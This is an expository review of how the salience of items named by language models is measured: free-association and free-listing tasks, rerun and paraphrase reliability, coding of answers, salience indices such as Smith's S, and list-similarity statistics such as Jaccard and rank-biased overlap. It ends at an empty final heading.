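# Reliability of language-model salience measures under paraphrase, seed and format changes

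## Asking a language model what comes to mind

In research on large language models, *salience* means how readily a model names an item when the prompt leaves the choice open. Researchers measure it by asking a model for the first items it produces in a category, such as animals, words that go with a cue, or the world's biggest problems. Items that the model names more often, or earlier in its list, count as more salient.

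Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, trace word association in psychology back to Francis Galton in 1880, but its use on language models is recent. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, want to compare the stereotypes of models with those of people. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, want to know which answers to climate change people stop hearing about as they increasingly get their information from a few models. Both uses assume that the scores would be much the same if someone repeated the question or worded it slightly differently.

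### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose the cue is "sea" and the model gives "water" a 60% probability of being the first word and "ocean" 15%. If the software draws "ocean", the probabilities for the second word change because "ocean" is now part of the text, so the words in a list are not independent draws.

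The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and a *run* is one answer to one prompt in a fresh context. Two runs of the same model and prompt can return different lists if their seeds differ. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore treat a response as one realization of a random variable, which is not enough to characterize a model. They send the same prompt N times, each time in a new session with no earlier context, and estimate the probability of an answer that appears n times as n/N. For lists, the equivalent is the *inclusion frequency*, the share of runs in which the model names an item. A salience claim is about this distribution, so one list that includes "salt" shows little more than that the model can name salt.

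Counting how often a model names an item can also miss rare items. An item with a 2% chance of appearing in any one run will be missing from all of 50 independent runs about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50), so its absence from a small sample is weak evidence that the model never names it. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that nobody outside the company that runs a closed model can verify that repeated calls to it are independent.

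Repeated runs of a language model are not equivalent to answers from many respondents, because they all come from one model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a test in which a model answered opinion-survey questions under an assigned persona, 50 times for each of 100 pairings of persona and question. In 57 pairings, all 50 answers were the same, though an open list leaves more room for variation than a survey question with fixed options.

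### The main tasks

In *free association*, the model gets a cue word and returns the first words it connects with that cue. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, gave eight models 5,000 English nouns one at a time and collected five associates per run, with 126 runs for each noun. Vintar and Javoršek used 40 emotionally loaded Slovenian words, asked "What does the word X remind you of?" and allowed three answers.

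*Free listing* starts from a category or an open question. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) used the animal version, which psychologists call a semantic fluency task: "Name as many different animals as you can, one after another, separated by commas." It tested five models with 100 seeds each. People usually do this task under a time limit, which has no direct equivalent for a model, so *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) set a target length for each model list, drawn at random from the lengths of human participants' lists.

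The range of possible answers to an open question has less obvious boundaries. Peter and colleagues asked 29 models to give the best or most promising response to climate change in a single sentence, using 64 wordings and 50 runs per wording. Because the answers were sentences rather than lists, they used another model to extract keywords, which they then sorted into 48 topics. A topic's score is the share of the 50 runs that mention it. The scores therefore depend partly on the sorting, which agreed with manual checks in 89% of cases.

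Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models near-empty prompts such as "Actually," and recorded the topics of the continuations.

All of these differ from a forced choice, in which the experimenter supplies the candidates. Schiekiera and colleagues tested both forced choice and free association. In the forced-choice task, the model was given a cue with 16 words and picked the two most closely related to it. These choices matched the model's internal representations considerably better than its free associations did. The researchers attributed the gap to the open vocabulary of free association, which produces a sparse table of counts with little overlap between cues. But a forced choice cannot measure salience in the sense used here, because the model does not have to produce the item itself.

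### A full example: the "LLM World of Words"

The "LLM World of Words" of Abramski and colleagues copies a human dataset, the Small World of Words, in which online volunteers see a cue and type the first three words that come to mind. The published data hold about 100 people's answers for each cue. De Deyne and Storms (2008), in *Word associations*, explain that one word per person is too few because a very strong association, such as "red" for "blood", hides most of the others. Further responses give better estimates of the weak ones.

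Abramski and colleagues sent the 12,282 cues of the human dataset to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all small models now well behind the newest systems. For each cue, they instructed the model to "write the first 3 words you associate to it separated by a comma", keeping the answer as short as possible, with no additional text or line breaks. The prompt included one example, in which "sea" leads to "water, beach, sun". They ran the prompt 100 times for each cue.

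The researchers then cleaned the data by putting everything in lower case, removing articles, correcting spelling, turning plurals into singulars, and deleting answers that repeated the cue or each other. This left 11,545 cues. The salience score is a simple count, so if "cat" occurs 20 times among the responses to "dog", the link from dog to cat gets a weight of 20.

| Source of the responses | Different responses | Missing responses |
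|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 3.3% |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 15,275 | 1.7% |

Haiku's responses had less than a seventh of the variety of people's. A model with such a narrow range of responses will tend to look stable across runs, however good or bad the prompt is. Llama 3 came close to people in variety but not in content. Among the words that appeared in both its network and the human one, 81% of Llama 3's links were absent from the human network.

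The weights in the human and model datasets look alike but measure different things. A weight of 20 in the human data means that 20 out of 100 people gave the answer, while in the model data it means that one model gave the answer in 20 out of 100 runs.

The prompt's wording may also have affected the responses. Mistral returned "input", "output" and "association" far more often than people did, and Abramski and colleagues judge most of these responses invalid. "Input" and "output" are labels in the prompt's example. A prompt without those labels might well have produced different counts for "flower" or "monkey", even with no change in what the model associates with flowers or monkeys.

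All 100 repetitions used the same instruction and example, so the dataset can be used to measure how responses vary across reruns but not how they change when the prompt is reworded. The researchers caution that model outputs can be highly sensitive to variations in prompts. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses the counts to test whether the gender associations of words vary with how concrete the words are, so any quirks the original prompt introduced into the counts also enter that analysis.

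### Reliability and validity

*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines the reliability of test scores as their consistency across occasions of testing, editions of the test, or raters. For language models, these correspond fairly directly to runs, paraphrases (rewordings meant to leave the question unchanged), and whoever or whatever sorts the answers into items.

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe reliability as consistency over replications of a procedure, and insist that no definition of a replication is correct for every purpose. The investigator has to decide which conditions may vary. *Test-retest reliability*, the agreement between two measurements of the same thing by the same procedure, keeps the prompt fixed. A high value therefore does not show whether the result would hold under a paraphrase. Similarly, Lee and Harris say that a reliability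 coefficient computed from a single sitting of a school test ignores differences between occasions, and so probably overstates the test's reliability.

A score is valid if it means what the researcher takes it to mean. A constant bias can make a score invalid without making it unreliable. For example, if Mistral answered "input" to "flower" in every rerun, the score would be perfectly consistent but contain no information about flowers.

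*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from a model's summaries which questions about a text it treats as important. The resulting scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.96, but agreed only weakly to moderately with what people considered important. This limited agreement counts against the scores' validity if they are meant to stand in for human judgement, but much less if they are only meant to describe the model. Low salience of a topic is also poor evidence that a model knows little about it. Kwon and Zou report that the GPT-OSS models wrote about law in under 0.2% of their continuations, but do not necessarily do worse than other models on legal benchmarks.

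The check that accompanies the "LLM World of Words" also belongs under validity, although Abramski and colleagues present it as evidence of reliability. They built a network from the responses and simulated activation spreading from one word to another. More activation reached "nurse" from "doctor" than from "doctrine", and across 50 such target words, each with a related and an unrelated starting word, the activation levels tracked human reaction times. This is decent evidence that the networks capture relatedness, but it doesn't show whether "banana" would still come first for "apple" under another instruction.

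### Which changes a stable salience should survive

A new seed is the easiest case because the question stays the same. Individual lists may differ between runs, but the *salience profile*, the scores of all items for one model under one prompt, should differ only by sampling error. The agreement between runs of an identical prompt is the *rerun baseline*. A change to the prompt has an effect only if agreement between the original and changed prompts falls below this baseline.

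Rewording needs more care, because some rewordings change the question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants of a prompt to measure the same construct, and keeps the task, inserted content and answer format constant across them. Replacing "name" with "list" should not change the profile, but replacing "important problems" with "important environmental problems" should. If a model gave the same answers with and without "environmental", its answers would not reflect the narrower question.

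Real prompt sets mix close paraphrases with changes in meaning. The 64 wordings of Peter and colleagues swap "best" for "most promising", which is nearly a synonym, but they also swap "climate adaptation" for "resolve the climate crisis". Adaptation calls for flood defences, while resolving the crisis calls for lower emissions, so a model could reasonably name different topics because the question has changed. The researchers chose ambiguous terms deliberately to see how models interpret them. Details about the user can also change the answer. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT ranked climate change and environmental degradation first among the world's three biggest problems for a neutral user, but ranked environmental degradation third for a Republican persona. ChatGPT may have been tailoring its answer to the user, so counting the difference as measurement noise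 would be a mistake.

In *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials*, Playfoot and Burysek cite evidence that task instructions and design also affect people's answers. They studied how a person's response to one cue carries over to the next. Starting every run in a fresh context prevents this carry-over in models.

Inclusion frequencies will tend to rise when the prompt asks for a longer list, simply because a model that must give five words has more room for "salt" than a model limited to three. But the order should hold, with the items that lead the short list also leading the long one.

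Similarly, some format changes should not affect the result, while others change the task. Separating the answers with commas or line breaks should make no difference. Asking for a full sentence instead of a list might, since one sentence may hold only a single idea. Asking the model to choose from a menu of options is a different task.

Examples in the prompt are the hardest to judge because they demonstrate both a layout and a type of association. "Sea: water, beach, sun" lists things found together at the seaside. Replacing it with an example of the same type, such as "kitchen: pan, stove, sink", should leave the profile for "dog" unchanged. "Sea: ocean, lake, river" instead lists near-synonyms and members of the same category, so a model that then answered "wolf" and "puppy" for "dog" would be following the prompt well.

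### Comparing items or comparing models

Before anyone can say that a salience score is reliable, they have to say what it is supposed to tell apart. Measurement theory calls this the *object of measurement*. Wording, seed and format are then *facets*, conditions of the measurement that could have been otherwise. "Which items are salient to this model?" makes items the object. "Which model finds this item more salient?" makes models the object, and the same data can answer one question well and the other badly. Here are invented inclusion frequencies for the cue "sea":

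| Item | Model A, wording 1 | Model A, wording 2 | Model B, wording 1 | Model B, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| beach | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| salt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Water scores highest in every column, followed by beach and then salt. The rewording doesn't change this order because it moves no score by more than 0.1, while the items in each column differ by at least 0.2. It does change which model scores higher on each item, because the models' scores are so close. Water and beach are more salient for model A under the first wording and for model B under the second, and the reverse is true for salt.

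Published papers differ in what they treat as the object of measurement. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats the material being assessed as the object, and models and prompts as facets. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of safety tests, treats the models as the object, and the benchmarks and the software wrapped around each model as facets. Its generalizability coefficient, the expected share of score variance due to the object rather than the facets, was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. With only five models in the analysis, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the coefficient is low or high.

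If every answer contains exactly three different words, the inclusion frequencies of all possible items add up to three for every model, so no model can have a higher salience score than another on every item. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) notes the same kind of effect in preference scores, where standardizing within each instrument sets the overall difference between models to zero. A comparison between models therefore has to be about particular items and show that the gap on those items is larger than the shifts a new seed or a fair paraphrase would produce.

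## From raw answers to salience scores

Suppose a model gets the request "Name three of the world's biggest problems" in four separate runs and returns these lists:

| Run | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | climate | war | poverty |
| 2 | climate | poverty | disease |
| 3 | war | climate | inequality |
| 4 | climate | war | disease |

A model might answer "climate change" in one run and "global warming" in another. In other runs, it might write a paragraph or refuse to answer. Before anyone can calculate a score, a person or a program has to turn each answer into a list of items, which researchers call *coding*. Mistakes and judgement calls in coding can make a model look more or less consistent than it is.

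Much of the detailed evidence on coding models' answers comes from studies in which models recommend brands. Asking for advice is a different task from free association, but researchers turn text into counts the same way in both.

### Deciding what counts as one item

If a model separates its items with commas, a program can split the answer at the commas. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) told six models to return up to five brand names in JSON, which programs can read directly, with no other text. Ordinary sentences are harder to split. "War and the famines it causes" could count as one problem or two, so the coder needs a rule for coding such phrases the same way every time.

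The coder then merges different names for the same thing. In *Where there's smoke, there's fire*, a free-listing study about electronic cigarettes, two researchers combined singulars, plurals and synonyms, so that "teenagers", "teens", "youth" and "kids" all became "young people". They kept each person's original list and checked against it that merging had preserved the meaning.

How broad to make an item is a harder decision, and it can change the measured overlap between runs even when the model's words stay the same. Suppose run 3 originally read "war, global warming, inequality". Without merging, it shares only "war" with run 1, out of five distinct items in the two lists. Their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, is therefore 0.2. Merging "global warming" with "climate" raises it to 0.5, and also combining poverty and inequality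 as "economic problems" raises it to 1.

Broader items usually make a model look more stable, but they also make the scores less informative. A researcher who wants to know whether a model names poverty more readily than inequality can't use an item that combines the two. The right breadth depends on the question, and brand studies have made different choices. Malthouse and colleagues counted product lines under the parent brand. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) did not count "AWS", Amazon's cloud-computing service, as a mention of Amazon, because an answer that suggests AWS as infrastructure does not recommend the retailer.

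Broad items also create repeats. *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures* sorted free-list answers into 27 categories, and some categories then appeared more than once in the same list. The study kept only the first mention, because repeats can inflate a salience score. For example, if "poverty" and "inequality" both count as "economic problems", that category takes first and third place in the list "poverty, climate, inequality". If first place is worth 1 and third place 1/3, the category scores 1.33 in a single run, when the maximum should be 1. *AnthroTools*, a software package for analysing free lists, has a setting for handling such repeats. Once the repeat is removed, researchers still have to choose whether to count the list as having three entries or two, which can change the score for "climate".

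The coder also needs to decide which items to score. Malthouse and colleagues drew up their list of brands mainly from market data and added others that had appeared in trial runs. Well-known brands that no model recommended, such as L.L.Bean for hiking jackets, therefore scored zero. A list taken only from the answers would have left those brands out of the analysis.

A fixed list can hide items too. Żatuchin tracked ten brands in each of five industries. For 19 of 250 questions, no tracked brand appeared in at least half of the answers. Provisional results from a language model's reading of the full answers suggest that most of these gaps came from the choice of tracked brands, rather than because the answers lacked a clear favourite.

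Names that appear in the prompt need separate treatment, because a model that repeats them has not produced them unprompted. In Żatuchin's paper, 55 of the 250 questions named a tracked brand, mostly because they asked for a comparison between two brands, but the first version described all 250 as free of brand names. The revised version reports results both with and without the comparison questions.

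### How coding errors change the results

Żatuchin asked three systems (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro) each of the 250 questions five times in February 2026, producing 3,750 answers. The original analysis searched for each brand name as a string of letters, ignoring capitals. It found the consulting firm EY in 2,912 answers, because "ey" also occurs in "they", "key" and "journey". After the correction, the count fell to 437. In the consulting questions alone, EY's average inclusion frequency dropped from 0.955 to 0.588, which moved it from first place to sixth out of ten. Total recorded brand mentions fell by about a quarter, from 14,005 to 10,463.

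A repeatability test would not have caught this error. Most long English answers contain a word like "they" or "key", so EY would have scored highly across nearly all runs and wordings.

The original analysis also understated how often the three systems agreed. It found that they shared the same most-named brand for 41.6% of questions, compared with 57.2% in the revised analysis. Several corrections contributed to this change, and the effect of each depends on the order in which they are applied. Averaged over all orders, better matching added about nine percentage points, restricting the most-named brand to the question's own industry added about ten, and a stricter rule for answers that named no tracked brand subtracted about six.

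The new matcher accepts only whole words. For names that are also ordinary words it requires capital letters, and for eight names it also checks the neighbouring words, so that "H&R Block" is not counted as a mention of the payments company Block. This check can fail if an answer puts only the word "Block" in bold, because the formatting marks hide "H&R" from the program. Żatuchin found such marks in 458 of the 2,850 accepted matches for these eight names, though removing them would not have changed any of the decisions. The problem matters more for a study of answer formats, because a prompt that makes a model use more bold type could change the counts without changing the items.

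Ignoring short names to avoid false matches can mean missing real mentions. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) ignored names of fewer than three characters but made exceptions for a few known brands, including EY and BP. Without an exception, the rule would have deleted EY from every answer. They also excluded words such as "Up" and "Pro" that often produce false matches.

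Jack and colleagues used two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, as judges to extract the brands from each answer. The average Jaccard similarity between the two judges' lists for the same answer was 0.65 to 0.67 for recommended brands and 0.62 to 0.69 for all mentions, depending on which model had written the answer. Two lists of five brands that share four have a similarity of 0.67. If a different judge had coded each run, even identical answers could have appeared to differ by about a third.

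To avoid this, Jack and colleagues gave every answer to both judges and counted a brand only when both found it. This makes the results depend less on one judge's quirks, but they acknowledge that it undercounts brands. It may also leave some false variation, since the judges could agree on a borderline brand in one run and disagree about it in the next.

Human coders also disagree. In *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius*, two people coded free lists with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.94), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, two coders agreed on 85% of the responses they both coded. These figures are not directly comparable with the Jaccard values for the model judges, but they show that coders already disagreed before language models were used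 for coding.

Agreement between coders doesn't prove that they are right either, since two language models could easily share the same mistake. Żatuchin had two models check 300 of the new matcher's hits, and both accepted all 300. In a check for missed brands, the matcher found 278 of 282 mentions, and all four misses were references to AWS. Żatuchin's own check by hand was still pending.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how coding can change the apparent variation between runs. It measures variation by dividing the variance of the number of brands per answer by the mean, which would give 1 if brands turned up at random at a constant rate. For Gemini's repeated answers to a gift question, a count using a dictionary of brand names gave a ratio of 0.94, while a later extraction from the same answers gave 2.37. The first figure suggests slightly less variation than chance would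 produce, and the second suggests more than twice as much as chance. The paper's correction notice reports another coding error, in which an earlier test for change over time used a data field that counted the word "Research".

Researchers can measure coding error by storing the raw answers and coding them twice. If the coder is itself a language model, some of the difference between two runs may come from randomness in the coder's output.

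### Empty, refused and incomplete answers

Suppose a model refuses in 10 of 50 runs and names climate in 30 of the other 40. The inclusion frequency of climate is 0.75 if the researcher divides by the valid answers and 0.60 if by all the runs. The first figure measures how often the model names climate when it answers, and the second estimates how often a user would see climate named.

In Żatuchin's brand study, 136 of the February answers were empty, all of them from GPT-5.2. They were unevenly spread, with 83 in response to comparison questions, and for 13 questions all five GPT-5.2 answers were empty. Żatuchin therefore reports some results both with and without the empty answers. For 81.6% of the questions, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the non-empty answers. The figure falls to 76.0% if empty answers are counted as naming no brand.

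None of the answers were empty when Żatuchin repeated the study in September. Dividing by all the runs would therefore have made some brands look more salient than in February, even if the non-empty answers had stayed the same. Żatuchin could not determine why some of the February answers were empty, because the first round stored only the text.

The same problem can affect a test of paraphrases. If one wording leads to more refusals, dividing by all the runs will tend to lower every item's score. Leaving out the refusals avoids this, but the remaining runs may not be typical. Reporting the refusal rate for each wording would at least show readers which of these problems they face.

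Token limits can also cut answers short. In September, 126 of GPT-5.2's 1,250 answers reached the 1,024-token limit, so some may have ended mid-list. Any items that would have followed go uncounted for a reason unrelated to their salience. Żatuchin flagged these answers and repeated the comparisons between February and September without them.

Other answers break the instructions but remain usable. If a model adds an introductory sentence, the coder can ignore it. If it gives five items when the prompt asked for three, the coder can keep all five or only the first three, but should apply the same rule to every prompt. Discarding all such answers is riskier, because some wordings may produce more of them than others.

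### The formulas

Once each answer is a clean list, several scores are available. In the formulas below, N is the number of runs and F is the number of runs that name the item. R is the item's position in a run, and L is the length of that run's list. In the two scores that sum over runs, a run that does not name the item contributes zero.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Inclusion frequency | F / N |
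| First-mention share | (number of runs in which R = 1) / N |
| Smith's S | sum of (L − R + 1) / L over the runs, divided by N |
| Sutrop's cognitive salience index | F / (N × mean R in the runs that name the item) |
| Mean reciprocal rank | sum of 1 / R over the runs, divided by N |

Two of these measures come from anthropology, where each list comes from a person instead of a model run. *Salience Counts* (Smith, Furbee and colleagues, 1995) ranked English colour terms with an index that combined how often and how early people named them. Urmas Sutrop published his index in 2001. Mean reciprocal rank comes from research on search engines. Malthouse and colleagues apply it to brands, alongside an inclusion frequency that counts only appearances in the first *k* positions.

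In the four-run example, the weights in Smith's S are 1 for first place, 2/3 for second and 1/3 for third. Climate comes first three times and second once, so its score is (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1) / 4 = 0.917. Its mean position is 1.25, which gives a Sutrop index of 4 / (4 × 1.25) = 0.80. War appears in only three runs, where it comes second, first and second, so its Smith's S is (2/3 + 1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.583. Its mean position is 1.67, which gives a Sutrop index of 3 / (4 × 1.67) = 0.45.

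| Item | Inclusion frequency | First-mention share | Smith's S | Sutrop's index | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| climate | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.917 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| war | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.45 | 0.500 |
| poverty | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.208 |
| disease | 0.50 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| inequality | 0.25 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

All five scores rank climate first and war second, but they differ on the rest. Poverty and disease have the same inclusion frequency, while the three scores that use the full order rank poverty higher because it came second in one list. Score sizes are comparable only within the same formula, since the same four lists give climate 0.917 on Smith's S and 0.80 on Sutrop's index.

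### Different versions of Smith's S

Readers also need to check which formula a paper uses for "Smith's S". Smith and Borgatti published a correction to the measure in 1997. The corrected form, used in *Where there's smoke, there's fire*, divides by L inside the sum, so first place earns 1 in a list of any length. The formula in *Student, Staff, and Faculty Perspectives on Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence* still divides outside the sum. First place then earns 3 points in a list of three and 10 in a list of ten, and dividing the total by a single L leaves the longer list with more than three times the influence. The same paper defines N as the number of items on the list instead of the number of lists. The position of the division makes no difference when all lists have the same length, so the uncorrected form would go unnoticed in a dataset where every answer has exactly three words.

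The formula in *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* leaves out the "+ 1", so the last item in every list gets a weight of zero. In the four-run example, disease would score 0 even though it appears in half the runs, and climate would fall from 0.917 to 0.583.

*Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* deliberately changes the formula. After weighting the items by position, the researchers rescaled each person's weights to add up to one, so that people with long lists did not count for more than people with short ones. In a list of three, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Climate would then score 0.458 in the four-run example, half its usual value. The items keep the same ranking here because the lists are equally long, but first place in a list of nine would be worth only 0.2. The researchers also call this score Smith's S, so a reader comparing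 it with the ordinary version could think salience had changed when only the formula had.

### List length and order

Suppose a model first lists "climate, war, poverty" and then, when the prompt asks for ten problems, gives the same three followed by seven others. Smith's S is the only one of the five scores that changes for the original three items. Poverty's weight rises from 1/3 to 8/10, because third place out of ten is relatively high. A study that used Smith's S to test the effect of list length would report a large change even though the first three answers were the same.

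The other scores can still change if the longer list includes items that the shorter one had no room for. Counting only the first three positions in both lists removes this difference. Robbins, Nolan and Chen (2017) offer another index, B′, in *An Improved Measure of Cognitive Salience in Free Listing Tasks*. It ranges from 0 to 1 regardless of the length of the lists or the number of people. This puts scores on a common scale, but it can't show what a model would have named if the prompt had allowed it to continue.

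Sutrop's index can fall when a model names an item more often. An item that comes first in one of four runs and is missing from the others has an index of 1 / (4 × 1) = 0.25. If a second run also names it, but in tenth place, its mean position becomes 5.5 and the index drops to 2 / (4 × 5.5) = 0.09. Mean reciprocal rank rises slightly in the same case, from 0.25 to 0.275. Sutrop's index is therefore awkward for comparing short lists with long ones, because longer lists add late mentions like this.

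Inclusion frequency ignores order, unless the researcher counts only the first few positions. The other four scores assume that order carries information. According to *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, Smith's S assumes that the most salient items are those people mention early and often. The *Anthrotools Paper* explains a concept's salience as its cognitive accessibility, its importance, or both.

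A language model produces the first item before any other item is in the text, which makes first-mention share the easiest score to interpret. But this score discards most of the data. It can't separate poverty, disease and inequality in the example, since none of them ever comes first. The order of later items may reflect what the model has already written, and a model might also sort its list alphabetically or put its main point last.

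In brand recommendations, order does seem to add information. Malthouse and colleagues found that DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of cordless drills, giving all five an inclusion frequency of 1. Their mean reciprocal ranks differed, with DeWalt's the highest. In Żatuchin's brand study, Deloitte had a slightly higher average inclusion frequency than McKinsey, at 0.749 against 0.731. When Żatuchin weighted each mention by the reciprocal of its position, McKinsey scored well above Deloitte, at 0.557 against 0.333. The two measures rank the firms differently, so deciding which firm is more salient requires an argument about what order means for these systems.

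Bimler and Uusküla (2021), in *Two Indices Are Better than One*, point out that frequency and mean position are imperfectly related, and recommend plotting both instead of using one combined score. This is particularly useful for testing prompt changes. If a new wording moves "war" from first place to third but leaves it in every list, the plot shows a change in order with no change in inclusion, whereas a fall in Smith's S could mean that the item was listed later or less often.

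Any salience score calculated from a limited number of runs is an estimate. Major-Smith and Purzycki, in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, observe that most free-list research relies on single values. They show how to measure the uncertainty by resampling the individual lists many times, recalculating the score each time, and using the spread of the results. For a model, each run is one list. In the four-run example, war has an inclusion frequency of 0.75, but about 26% of resamples would give 0.5 or lower. With so few runs, even a fairly large drop under a new wording could easily be due to chance.

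## Statistics for comparing lists and salience profiles

Running a prompt more times reduces the effect of chance on a score, but the researcher still has to choose a statistic for comparing the results. Some statistics compare two lists, some compare two salience profiles, and some summarise agreement across many runs. The choice matters because different statistics can give opposite impressions of the same answers.

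### Comparing two lists

The strictest measure is exact match, which equals 1 if two lists contain the same items in the same order and 0 otherwise. No two of the four lists in the running example match exactly. Exact match works for tasks with a single short answer, but for lists it gives a swap of second and third place the same score of 0 as a completely different answer.

Jaccard similarity also ranges from 0 to 1 but ignores order. Runs 1 and 2 ("climate, war, poverty" and "climate, poverty, disease") share two of four distinct items, so they score 0.5, even though two of the three items in each list also appear in the other. For lists of equal length, the share of each list that also appears in the other is 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. Jack and colleagues use this conversion for brand recommendations but seem to have misapplied it. They estimate that about 33–38%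 of each list changes between reruns, while the formula gives 24–33% for their Jaccard values of 0.50 to 0.61.

Jaccard similarity also falls when lists differ in length. A five-item list and a ten-item list can score at most 0.5, even if the longer list contains every item in the shorter one, because they then share only five of ten distinct items.

*Top-k overlap* avoids this problem by counting the items that appear in the first k positions of both lists and dividing by k. In this case, comparing the first five items of each list would give 1. The result can depend heavily on k, though. Runs 1 and 3 begin "climate, war" and "war, climate", so their overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. *Average overlap* is the mean of the overlaps at every value of k. *How Many Topics?* (2014) presents it as a way to give the top of a list more weight.

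Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed *rank-biased overlap* (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common, such as results from two search engines. If A₁ is the overlap at depth 1, A₂ the overlap at depth 2, and so on, then:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. The researcher sets its parameter p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. With p = 0.5, the first three depths have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

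| Runs compared | Jaccard | Overlap at 1 | Overlap at 2 | Overlap at 3 | Average overlap | RBO (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The RBO formula sums overlaps at infinitely many depths, but these lists stop after three items. The table therefore gives the extrapolated score, which assumes that the overlap at the last known depth continues. Webber and colleagues also provide lower and upper bounds, which cover the worst and best possible matches among the unseen items. For runs 1 and 2, with p = 0.5, the bounds are 0.76 and 0.83.

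*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) uses p = 0.9, among other values, for search results, which corresponds to comparing about ten results. For runs 1 and 2, this value would widen the bounds to 0.37 and 0.93, because 73% of the weight would fall on positions after the third. Free-association studies that ask for three words need a much smaller p. Even then, the extrapolated part covers items beyond the three requested.

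### The rerun baseline

Suppose a model considers 30 problems equally important and names three of them at random in each run, so each problem has an inclusion frequency of 0.1. Even with the same model and prompt, 72% of pairs of runs would have no item in common, and the average Jaccard similarity would be 0.06. A low score between an original prompt and a paraphrase might therefore come from the range of possible answers rather than the rewording.

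Researchers can separate these explanations by calculating the same statistic between reruns of one prompt. In the four-run example, five of the six pairs have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and the other pair (runs 2 and 3) has 0.2. The average, 0.45, is the rerun baseline. If runs of a paraphrase also averaged 0.45 against these four runs, researchers would have little reason to think the wording mattered, even though 0.45 is far from 1.

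A little algebra shows exactly what the comparison measures. Let q be an item's inclusion frequency under the original prompt and r its inclusion frequency under the paraphrase. Two independent runs of the original share, on average, as many items as the sum of q² over all items. For two runs of the paraphrase the figure is the sum of r², and for one run of each it is the sum of q × r. The difference between the average rerun overlap and the overlap across prompts is then:

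½(Σq² + Σr²) − Σqr = ½Σ(q − r)²

The overlap across prompts is lower than the baseline by half the sum of the squared differences between the two profiles, so it equals the baseline only if the profiles are identical. This result is exact for the number of shared items but approximate for Jaccard similarity. It assumes that separate runs are independent, but items within a list can depend on each other.

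The formula averages rerun agreement for both prompts because a baseline from only one can hide the effect of a change in wording. Suppose that under one wording a model names one problem at random from ten equally likely options, including climate, while under another it always names climate. Two runs of the first wording agree 10% of the time, and so do a run of the first and a run of the second. If the baseline used only the first wording's reruns, the change would appear to have no effect. But runs of the second wording always agree with each other, so averaging the two rerun rates gives a baseline of 55% and a gap of 45 percentage points.

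The baseline should also come from the prompts being tested. Jack and colleagues measured theirs on 50 prompts, separately from the roughly 20 base prompts they reworded. If the 50 prompts had narrower ranges of plausible answers, part of the gap between reruns and paraphrases would come from the choice of prompts. They ran each paraphrase 20 times, so they could have calculated a matching baseline from those runs.

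To test whether two wordings produce different answers, one can pool their runs, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and check how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones did. This is more useful than testing whether the answers overlap more than they would by chance. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* does the latter for species, testing whether two of them occur in the same places more often than if they were independent. Two prompts about the world's problems would easily pass such a test, since the answers to both would mention climate and war.

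### Comparing two salience profiles

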